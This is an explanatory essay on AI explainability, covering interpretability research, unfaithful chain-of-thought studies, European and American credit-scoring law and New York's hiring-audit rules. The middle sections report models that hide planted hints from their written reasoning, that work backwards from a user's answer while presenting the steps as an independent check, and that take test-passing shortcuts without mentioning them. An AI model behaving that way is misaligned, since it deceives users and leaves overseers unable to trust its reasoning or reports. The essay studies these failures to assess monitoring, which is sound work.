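In a linear model with two weights, the gradient is just those weights, so changing them must change the explanation. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested real networks by replacing their trained weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and comparing the maps before and after. It also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the labels had no real relationship to the images.

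According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data, even though both methods had performed very well on other measures. A map that outlines a bird looks convincing because there is a bird in the photograph, but a method can find that outline without using anything the network has learned.

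Later work narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. One test ranked the pixels by importance before and after the weights were randomized, and the correlation between the rankings fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random.

The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right one, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed. Nobody has a correct map to compare with for an ordinary photograph. Passing the original test shows only that a map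 depends on the model in some way, not that it is faithful.

Explanation methods also contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and most had encountered such contradictions at work. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on tables, text and images, including the COMPAS data. They measured how often two methods picked the same most important inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed on all three, and practitioners who saw conflicting explanations tended to choose between them by habit or personal preference.

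The methods can disagree without either being wrong. Under Model 2, the gradient at five accounts is negative because one more account would lower the score, while the Shapley share is positive because having five accounts gives a higher score than having none. A loan officer who tells the applicant that her accounts "counted in her favour" has chosen the comparison with having none, perhaps without realising it.

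### When the explainer has something to gain

Engineers looking for a fault in their own model can tolerate this ambiguity. They try several methods, follow up whatever looks odd and lose little if a lead turns out false. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that the same methods fail when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposed interests.

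A lender defending a refusal chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the reference group. The applicant sees only the result. If she suspects that the lender penalises people with new accounts, the lender can compare her with applicants under 25 and truthfully report that, by this comparison, account age contributed nothing to the refusal. She can't show that the comparison was wrong, because there is no independent standard for choosing one. A company willing to deceive can go further and build its model so that explanation software gives innocent-looking reasons.

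A regulator could prescribe one method and one reference group for everybody. This would stop lenders from picking a convenient comparison for each complaint, but the prescribed method would still have the weaknesses that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. Bordt and colleagues add that an authority with enough access to check a company's explanations could examine the model directly and would have little need for the explanations. This argument is persuasive for regulators, who can run thousands of test cases, but it leaves open what to give an applicant who can run none. Rudin concludes from limits like these that high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation.

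### What designers can trace inside a language model

A model's designers have more information about it than anyone else, including its parameters, its training data and a record of all its internal activity, but they usually still can't say how it arrived at an answer. Anthropic staff wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 post on their own research, that "we don’t understand how models do most of the things they do."

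Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that a model's output gets harder to explain as the model grows. An explanation has to stay about the same length because people can take in only so much. GPT-3 has roughly 97,000 times as many parameters as the digit network, so a one-page account of one of its outputs has to leave out correspondingly more. The training data are no easier to survey. Sarkar calculates that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the text used for GPT-3.

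A short explanation can be accurate if it describes the model at the right level. Sarkar gives the example of physicists, who can predict much about how water flows using equations that ignore its molecules. Whether anybody can explain a language model depends partly on whether it can be described at a similar level, with fewer parts than it has parameters, and whether those parts behave in regular ways.

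Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, is an attempt to find one. It works roughly as follows.

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the language model. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at any moment, which encourages each to respond to something people can recognise, such as numbers that end in 6.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature drives the others and the output. They draw this as a graph and delete the weak links.
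3. They label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap the activity that corresponds to a feature, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters because the features belong to an imitation of the model. Without that step, Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another would apply in full. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a test in which researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the activity for "opposite" with the activity for "synonym", or "small" with "hot", the answers changed accordingly in each language. This is good evidence that they had found something the model uses.

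The same method showed that a model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. When asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. The trace showed two sets of features working in parallel, one estimating that the answer was in the low nineties and the other working out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Its training text contains many descriptions of this procedure, and the model reproduced one. The explanation justifies the answer, since anyone can check the carrying, but it does not describe how the model produced it.

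This hardly matters with sums, but it does in another example. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the answer 4. According to the trace, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by five. The written steps looked like an independent check of the user's answer, but the model had worked backwards from that answer. An auditor who asked a model to check a colleague's figures could be misled in the same way.

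Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph captured only part of the calculation, and a person needed several hours to work through a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours each, tracing the housing agency's 10,600 refusals in the earlier example would take 21,200 hours, and three quarters of the applicants might still have no explanation.

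### Written reasoning and planted hints

Many language models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If this text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, it would explain the output without further analysis.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A, and others were improper, such as the answer in a file that the model was apparently not supposed to see. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers had good reason to believe that the hint had caused the switch. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25%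 of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. The passages that left the hint out were on average longer than those that included it, so the omissions were not due to lack of space.

The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six tasks, their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

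Companies have since replaced both models, and the results vary a good deal. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews other ways of measuring faithfulness, such as checking whether the answer changes when researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it. According to the review, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a company can't apply one measurement to every case. In one experiment it covers, three reasoning models were much more faithful than models that don't reason in writing first. Planted hints are also a harsh test, and plain contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers are much rarer on ordinary questions, although researchers have still found some.

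*Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can catch problems by reading the reasoning. A model that scores loan applications might truthfully write that it considered income and debts, but leave out that it also used the applicant's postcode. A supervisor looking for discrimination would then miss it.

### Fewer admissions, more shortcuts

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts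 became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, and their number rose in proportion to the signs of them, there would have been 126 by the end. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

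Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. The frequency of suspicious words stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. It was one small run, but the mechanism is simple, since a model produces fewer admissions if training punishes them. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

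Avoiding that mistake doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is informative. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning on request better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not exist yet. More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So a company that relies on written reasoning as evidence has to test it again with each new model.

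### A case for using unfaithful rationales

Some researchers think a rationale can help accountability even if it isn't faithful. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) start from Bovens's definition of accountability. They point out that a forum, such as a court, judges the explanation it receives because it can't observe the actor's thinking. They propose treating the model as a "proxy actor" in an audit, without suggesting that it is a person or can bear blame. On this view, even a rationale produced after the fact shows which values the model's training has favoured.

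The researchers tested the idea on three small models. They further trained one version of each model on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, taken from a collection based on Reddit posts, and another version on reversed rules that favoured self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In half of them, a personal assistant program discovers a secret that the user is keeping from a partner. In the other half, an administrative program finds that favouritism decided an appointment. In each case, the model had to choose whether to reveal the information and give its reasons.

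All three models trained on the reversed rules shifted from reasons about safety to reasons about self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. An auditor who read many of these rationales could suspect a problem in the training data and look for it. The auditor would not have to assume that any single rationale was faithful, only that rationales change when the training data change.

This supports one fairly limited use of rationales. A refused applicant wants to understand a single decision, and she can learn little about it from a pattern across hundreds of rationales. The experiment also points to a weakness in rationales, because instructions placed before a conversation could bring out or suppress the self-interested reasons. A company could therefore make its model sound responsible by adding a sentence. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the stated rationale diverged systematically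 from the chosen action.

The comparison with human actors is also incomplete, because a forum can punish an official for lying but can't punish a model for giving a false rationale. The company that runs the model does risk a penalty if a court or regulator treats the rationale as the company's own statement and holds the company responsible for it.

### Interpretability research in late 2026

If written reasoning is becoming less reliable, researchers can instead examine a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact, but a complete account had proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work that would help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google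 DeepMind, whose team announced in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

Translating internal activity into text has worked better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One receives a list of numbers recorded from inside the original model and writes a description in ordinary words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct the numbers.

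That reward does not require the description to be true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which an ordinary-looking sentence stood for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training for three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. In another exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the training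 data.

Other researchers think the field has given up on full explanation too soon. The pessimism came partly from units that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory held that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same units when they run short of space, so researchers would have to untangle them with a second model, as circuit tracing does. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that most of the tangle came from flaws in early network designs and weak tools. Researchers had found almost no units they could interpret in the last layer of an older image model. With ordinary improvements to the design, and the same size and training data, they could interpret between 99% and 100% of the units in that layer. Cammarata's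 working hypothesis is that people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the blogger testingthewaters (2026), summarises related evidence from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of unit activity in one kind of language model increased its loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mainly on a few units at any moment. The blogger expects at least some of this to carry over to the leading companies' models, but nobody outside those companies can check because the models' designs are secret.

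If Cammarata is right, large networks come closer to what Lipton called decomposable, since the units in the middle would have meanings too. A person still couldn't work through the calculation, and labeling every unit wouldn't by itself explain why the model produced a particular output. But an investigator who could trust the labels would know where to look, and could test a suspicion by changing a few units and running the model again.

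Anthropic is building some of the monitors it runs on its models around text translation. Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A developer can use them to form a theory about why a model misbehaved, then spend days checking it by other means. That is a reasonable way to investigate a serious incident, where a few outputs matter a lot and the developer has full access to the model. It is much less practical for a lender that bought its model from a supplier and has to explain thousands of refusals each month.

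## Whether an explanation lets a refused applicant contest the decision

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required explanations of some automated decisions since 2018. Credit is therefore a good test of whether explanations help the people who receive them. To contest a refusal, an applicant has to know what it was based on and be able to check whether the stated reasons are true. Somebody must also have the power to change the decision.

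### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. The woman, called CK in the court papers, asked the agency how it had reached its result. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In many of these cases they can also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

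In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting," and it showed her a very good score. That score should have easily got her a cheap phone contract, so the agency had apparently shown her a different assessment from the one the phone company used.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, then concluded that the agency had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing more since losing. CK sued again. The Vienna court now had to decide exactly what the agency must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who listed:

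- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (everyone aged 30 to 35, for example).

With this list, CK could have calculated her own score, as anyone can with the invented scorecard. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the formula was the real one. This second list was to cover at least 25 comparable people and include their names (Richard de la Tour, 2024, opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

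The Vienna court thought the right to an explanation would be useless without some way to check the explanation, because an agency could give applicants a false one. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled CK to verify what the agency told her.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not satisfy that right, nor would a description of every step, because neither is short and clear enough. The agency could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that for a score like CK's, it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

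They also dealt with the good score. If the agency had sent the phone company a different profile, CK could demand to see it, and the agency would have to explain how it had arrived at that result.

An agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at risk, but the CJEU held that no country may fix the outcome in advance.

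CK did not get the expert's list, and the CJEU's answer gave her no right to check the explanation itself. Richard de la Tour, the advocate general who advised the judges, had wanted to go further and let her confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. But he agreed that the agency could keep its algorithm secret, and it is hard to see how she could confirm the link if she could not redo the calculation. *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, notes that the judges left open what counts as meaningful information.

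### Three true explanations of one refusal

Counterfactual explanations suit models that nobody can read, because the lender only has to run the model again with changed data. Software usually searches for the smallest change that would have been enough. If *x* is the real application, *R* the model and *d* a measure of how different two applications are, it looks for the *x*′ that makes

*d*(*x*, *x*′) as small as possible, subject to *R*(*x*′) = approve

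Somebody has to choose *d*, and so decide whether repaying 1,000 euros is a bigger change than waiting three months.

Suppose a man applies to the lender with the invented scorecard. He has one late payment, accounts that are more than five years old on average, debts equal to half his total credit limit of 20,000 euros, five accounts in good standing and four credit applications in the past six months. He scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 40, and the lender refuses him because he needs 50.

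| "We would have approved you if…" | New total | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| "you had made no more than three credit applications in six months" | 50 | Wait, at no cost |
| "your debts had been below 30% of your limits" | 55 | Repay more than 4,000 euros |
| "you had made no late payments in two years" | 60 | Wait up to two years, or object if the entry is wrong |

All three statements are true, and the lender chooses which one to give him. If the late payment never happened, only the third would lead him to the mistake. If he gets the first, he will probably wait, reapply and get his loan, but the false entry will stay on his file and may count against him elsewhere. If he gets the second, he may repay 4,000 euros that he didn't need to repay. A lender that dislikes investigating complaints has a reason to give him one of the first two, and it can mislead him without writing anything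 false.

The more inputs a model has, the more changes the lender can choose from when it explains a refusal. If a model has 250 inputs and each could change in only one way, there are 250 single changes and 31,125 pairs. A regulator could narrow the lender's choice by requiring it to report every change that would have been enough on its own. That would have helped this man, but it wouldn't help an applicant who needs two changes at once. A counterfactual also doesn't oblige the lender to keep its model the same until the applicant reapplies.

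The GDPR also lets him look for the mistake by asking for a copy of the data the lender holds on him. The CJEU pointed out that this right is separate from the right to an explanation. When he uses it, the lender can't select just one entry to show him. As in the housing benefit example, though, the right helps only people whose data are wrong.

### How an applicant could check an explanation

The expert's 25 comparison cases would very probably have exposed a crude deception. If the agency had given CK a false formula that disagreed with the real one for one person in ten, she would have missed it only if all 25 cases happened to agree, a chance of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If the formulas disagreed for only one person in a hundred, the chance of missing the deception would be 78%. CK would also have to see 25 strangers' personal details, which is why the Vienna court asked whether a judge or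 regulator could look at them instead.

Without the formula, a refused applicant can do little on her own. She could change something about herself and reapply, but that is slow and tests one change at a time.

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, complains that European law gives people "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation." Companies write and select the explanations, and they have an interest in calming applicants. Regulators are already overworked, so a company can gain a long delay by claiming a trade secret. In another essay, *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš calls the ruling in that case a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest automated decisions.

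The first complaint slightly overstates the law, because an agency that describes principles it didn't apply has broken the rule the CJEU laid down. But it is largely right about what applicants can do when that happens. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency's explanation contradicted the refusal. If the agency had shown her a bad score and invented a plausible reason for it, she would have had no evidence to take to a judge.

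With the cryptographic commitments that Kroll and colleagues designed, a lender could publish a commitment to its model and later prove that the model would have approved the changed application, without revealing how the model works. That would prevent false counterfactuals, but the lender could still pick a convenient true one.

### The score of 85.96%

CK's claim depended on an earlier case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. In December 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Blasek (2025) notes that there would otherwise be a gap in protection when three parties are involved. Without the ruling, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

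The case began in July 2018, when a woman applied to borrow 5,000 euros from TeamBank, a German lender. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96% from a scorecard made specially for the bank. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. The woman had no record of missed payments and had kept up a mortgage. When she asked for reasons, SCHUFA sent her its standard description of the kinds of data it uses, and in June 2020 the regulator in the state of Hesse decided this was enough.

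In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden disagreed and held that SCHUFA must tell the applicant which of her data it had used, why they predict repayment, and whether her neighbourhood had played a part. SCHUFA must also rank the factors by influence, say how changes in individual entries would have altered the score, and explain why a score of 85.96% counted as a high risk. SCHUFA could keep its formulas and comparison groups secret.

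This requires much more than a single counterfactual and leaves SCHUFA less choice about what to tell her. Some choice remains, because a ranking by influence can depend on whom SCHUFA compares her with, as with the feature attribution methods discussed earlier. The judgment also came more than seven years after the refusal. It required the regulator to act against SCHUFA, which could still appeal, but it did not require the bank to reconsider the loan.

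Other German judges had already read the GDPR in different ways. In April 2025 the Bayreuth regional court held that an agency must explain how heavily each input counts and can't refuse by citing trade secrecy. The same month, the Munich II regional court found no such duty in a case without an automated decision, and accepted trade secrecy as a further reason to withhold the algorithm. In August the Landshut regional court rejected a request to correct a score, reasoning that a score is a value judgement and so can't be incorrect. On that view, an applicant can have a wrong entry removed but can't have her score corrected just because it is unfair.

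Austria's highest administrative court weakened applicants' position in two rulings on 11 June 2026. PPC Land reports that in one of them, the court held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data, so applicants can't obtain them through the right to a copy of their own data. The score itself is still personal data. The court did not decide whether an agency might have to disclose the statistics when explaining its logic.

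The other ruling, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), may matter more. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the score, and the lower court upheld that order because such scores can lead to automatic refusals. The higher court set this aside because the right to an explanation requires a concrete automated decision that had a real effect on the person, and nobody had established that the mail-order company made one. This is a sensible reading of the text, but a customer who finds that "pay by invoice" is missing from the checkout page may not know that anyone has refused him anything.

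### A score with twelve factors

In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can work out for themselves. According to the consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026), it replaced about 250 possible data points with twelve criteria, and a person's points add up to between 100 and 999. For the most heavily weighted criterion, PwC Legal reports that someone with no record of payment trouble gets 264 points, while someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Anyone can therefore work out that a default settled two years ago lowers a score by 112 points. SCHUFA gives no score while a default is unresolved.

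SCHUFA says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, SCHUFA had shown people a "basic score" since 2006, which its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, admitted did "not actually play a role" in lenders' decisions. The new arrangement would have solved CK's problem, because she could have seen the score the phone company saw, added up the points, and caught any mistake in the sum.

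People still complain about their scores. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), describes cases that came to its advice centres between March and May 2026. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common the problems are. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts got 695 points and felt the score had harmed him. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper supplier. SCHUFA says it doesn't use age, but a 22-year-old pointed out that he could hardly have an old bank account or a long history at one address.

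Some of these people understood the rule and thought it was unfair. The readable score let them make specific objections that nobody could have made to the old one, but no one is required to answer them. One person asked for a review and was told only that the score was correct and SCHUFA couldn't change it. Another wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address, and SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have to pay for. A third wrote in early April and had received no reply a month later.

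The points also explain only the score, not the refusal. An applicant with 695 points may not know whether the bank required 700 or 800, or whether it turned her down because of her income. vzbv lists this among the matters that § 37a, a new section of German data protection law, still has to settle. The section applies from November 2026 and sets out what agencies must disclose and which data they may use.

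### Whether the law produced the readable score

SCHUFA began its transparency campaign and the project for a simpler score in 2022, before either European judgment, so the timing doesn't support crediting the rulings for the change. While the first case was pending, Birkholz said, "How we score is not affected by the ruling," according to Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa*. BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, says that she began opening up the agency's procedures shortly after she took office.

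SCHUFA also gave a practical reason. In 2022 it launched an online simulator to show people how their behaviour would affect their score. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022), an article on a German technology site, called the simulator superficial. SCHUFA had more than 50 different scores, and the factors in them interacted. Taking out a credit card could affect six scores at once, so the agency could often tell people only that the effect depended on the individual case, and it would have to change the score before it could explain it well.

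Legal pressure had nevertheless started before 2022. The Wiesbaden court sent its questions to the CJEU in October 2021, and Germany's governing parties promised more transparency in credit scoring in their coalition agreement that year. SCHUFA's *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, links that promise to a draft law of February 2024. The draft already contained a § 37a, but the section became law only in May 2026, through a separate act on consumer credit. The threat of a law may therefore have contributed, along with years of public criticism. We can't tell how much from SCHUFA's statements, because a company has good reason to present a change as its own idea. The GDPR alone was not enough, since a credit agency in Austria was still disputing in June 2026 what it had to disclose.

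SCHUFA also described how the change affected accuracy. Its old models dated from 2016 and used data from 2014, so updating the data alone would have made the new score significantly better at separating good borrowers from bad ones. SCHUFA then removed factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, and the new score ended up roughly as accurate as the old one. SCHUFA gave up an improvement, but lenders were no worse off than before.

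SCHUFA's old scores already came from logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted factors. They were hard to follow because SCHUFA kept the weights secret and let factors interact, and it could fix both. CK's score must have been simple too, if the expert thought that a formula and a table of intervals would let her check it. So the main European cases concern scores that were opaque because companies kept them secret. No judge in these cases had to decide what a lender must do if it is willing to explain a refusal but can't. The CJEU's remark that complexity is no excuse suggests that such a lender would lose, but the lender could offer a counterfactual, which it can get from any model.

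### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so the applicant doesn't first have to prove that the refusal was automated. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it isn't enough for a lender to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

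The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there too long or not long enough. The lender may also pick the reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons may put different factors first. The man with 40 points might receive a letter listing "delinquent credit obligations" and "number of recent inquiries." He would then know to look for a mistake about late payments, but not whether a change in either factor would have been enough.

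A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives him some ways to follow this up. If the lender relied on a credit agency's score, it must tell him what that score was. He can then get a free copy of his report and dispute any errors in it. CK spent years in court trying to get this kind of information.

Complex models make it harder for lenders to comply, because a lender must know its principal reasons before it can state them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued guidance that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that lenders might be unable to confirm the accuracy of post-hoc explanations for less readable models. In 2023 it added that a lender can't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason is something else. Under new leadership, the bureau withdrew dozens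 of its guidance documents in May 2025, and it has shown much less interest in pursuing lenders. But such guidance only states how the bureau reads the law. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The person can ask whoever used the system, such as a bank, for a clear explanation of the part it played and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

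This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may add little for borrowers. The German act of May 2026 that contains § 37a also implements an EU directive on consumer credit. Under that directive, if a lender has assessed a consumer's creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can ask for an explanation, put their own case and have a human review the decision. The review may be more valuable than the explanation, because the person who hears the objection can approve the loan.

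Metikoš hopes that judges will read Article 86 as requiring readable models in high-stakes decisions, or at least much more access for critical outsiders. The article's wording doesn't clearly require either, and the CJEU has not yet interpreted it. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender would probably reply that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

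## Whether outside audits find discrimination in hiring and health care

An explanation covers one applicant's refusal, but discrimination often shows up only across thousands of decisions. In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require regular bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law doesn't require anyone to explain the model, so it tests whether audits can find discrimination without transparency. The results have been poor, but an audit of an American health care algorithm, which no law required, was much more successful.

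### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The law doesn't require anyone to explain how the tool weighs them or why it rejected a particular person.

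For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

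The New York law sets no minimum ratio. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. In the city's own example of an acceptable audit, for a tool that scores "culture fit," the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Employers can be fined for missing audits or notices, but not for bad results. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a different city agency handles those complaints.

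Illinois has taken almost the opposite approach. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, the state has forbidden employers since January 2026 to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit.

### How a ratio of 0.8 can hide a ratio of 0.69

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Now suppose that another 60 people applied without stating their sex. With invented numbers:

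| | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Sex not recorded | 15 of 30 | 5 of 30 | Unknown to the auditor |
| Everyone | 65 of 130 (50%) | 45 of 130 (35%) | 0.69 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 0.8 and a note that the tool had also assessed 60 people of unknown sex. The auditor can't guess the sex of those 60 people, because the city doesn't accept audits that infer people's sex or race.

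A reader could calculate how much the missing data might matter. If all 60 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 160, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.5. If all 60 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate such ranges and also report how the unrecorded applicants did. In this example, 20 of the 60 advanced, or 33%, compared with 45% of the other applicants. A reader who saw those rates would know that the unrecorded applicants were different, but the city's rule requires only the number of unrecorded applicants.

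Small groups cause another problem. Suppose a tool passes half of all applicants regardless of race, and one group has 20 members. There is about a 13% chance that seven or fewer of them will pass by luck alone, giving a ratio of 0.7 or less. If 50% of 50,000 men and 45% of 50,000 women advance, the ratio of 0.9 looks acceptable, but luck could not plausibly explain the difference. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

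Comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can also be misleading. A tool might score 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women above the median, for a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

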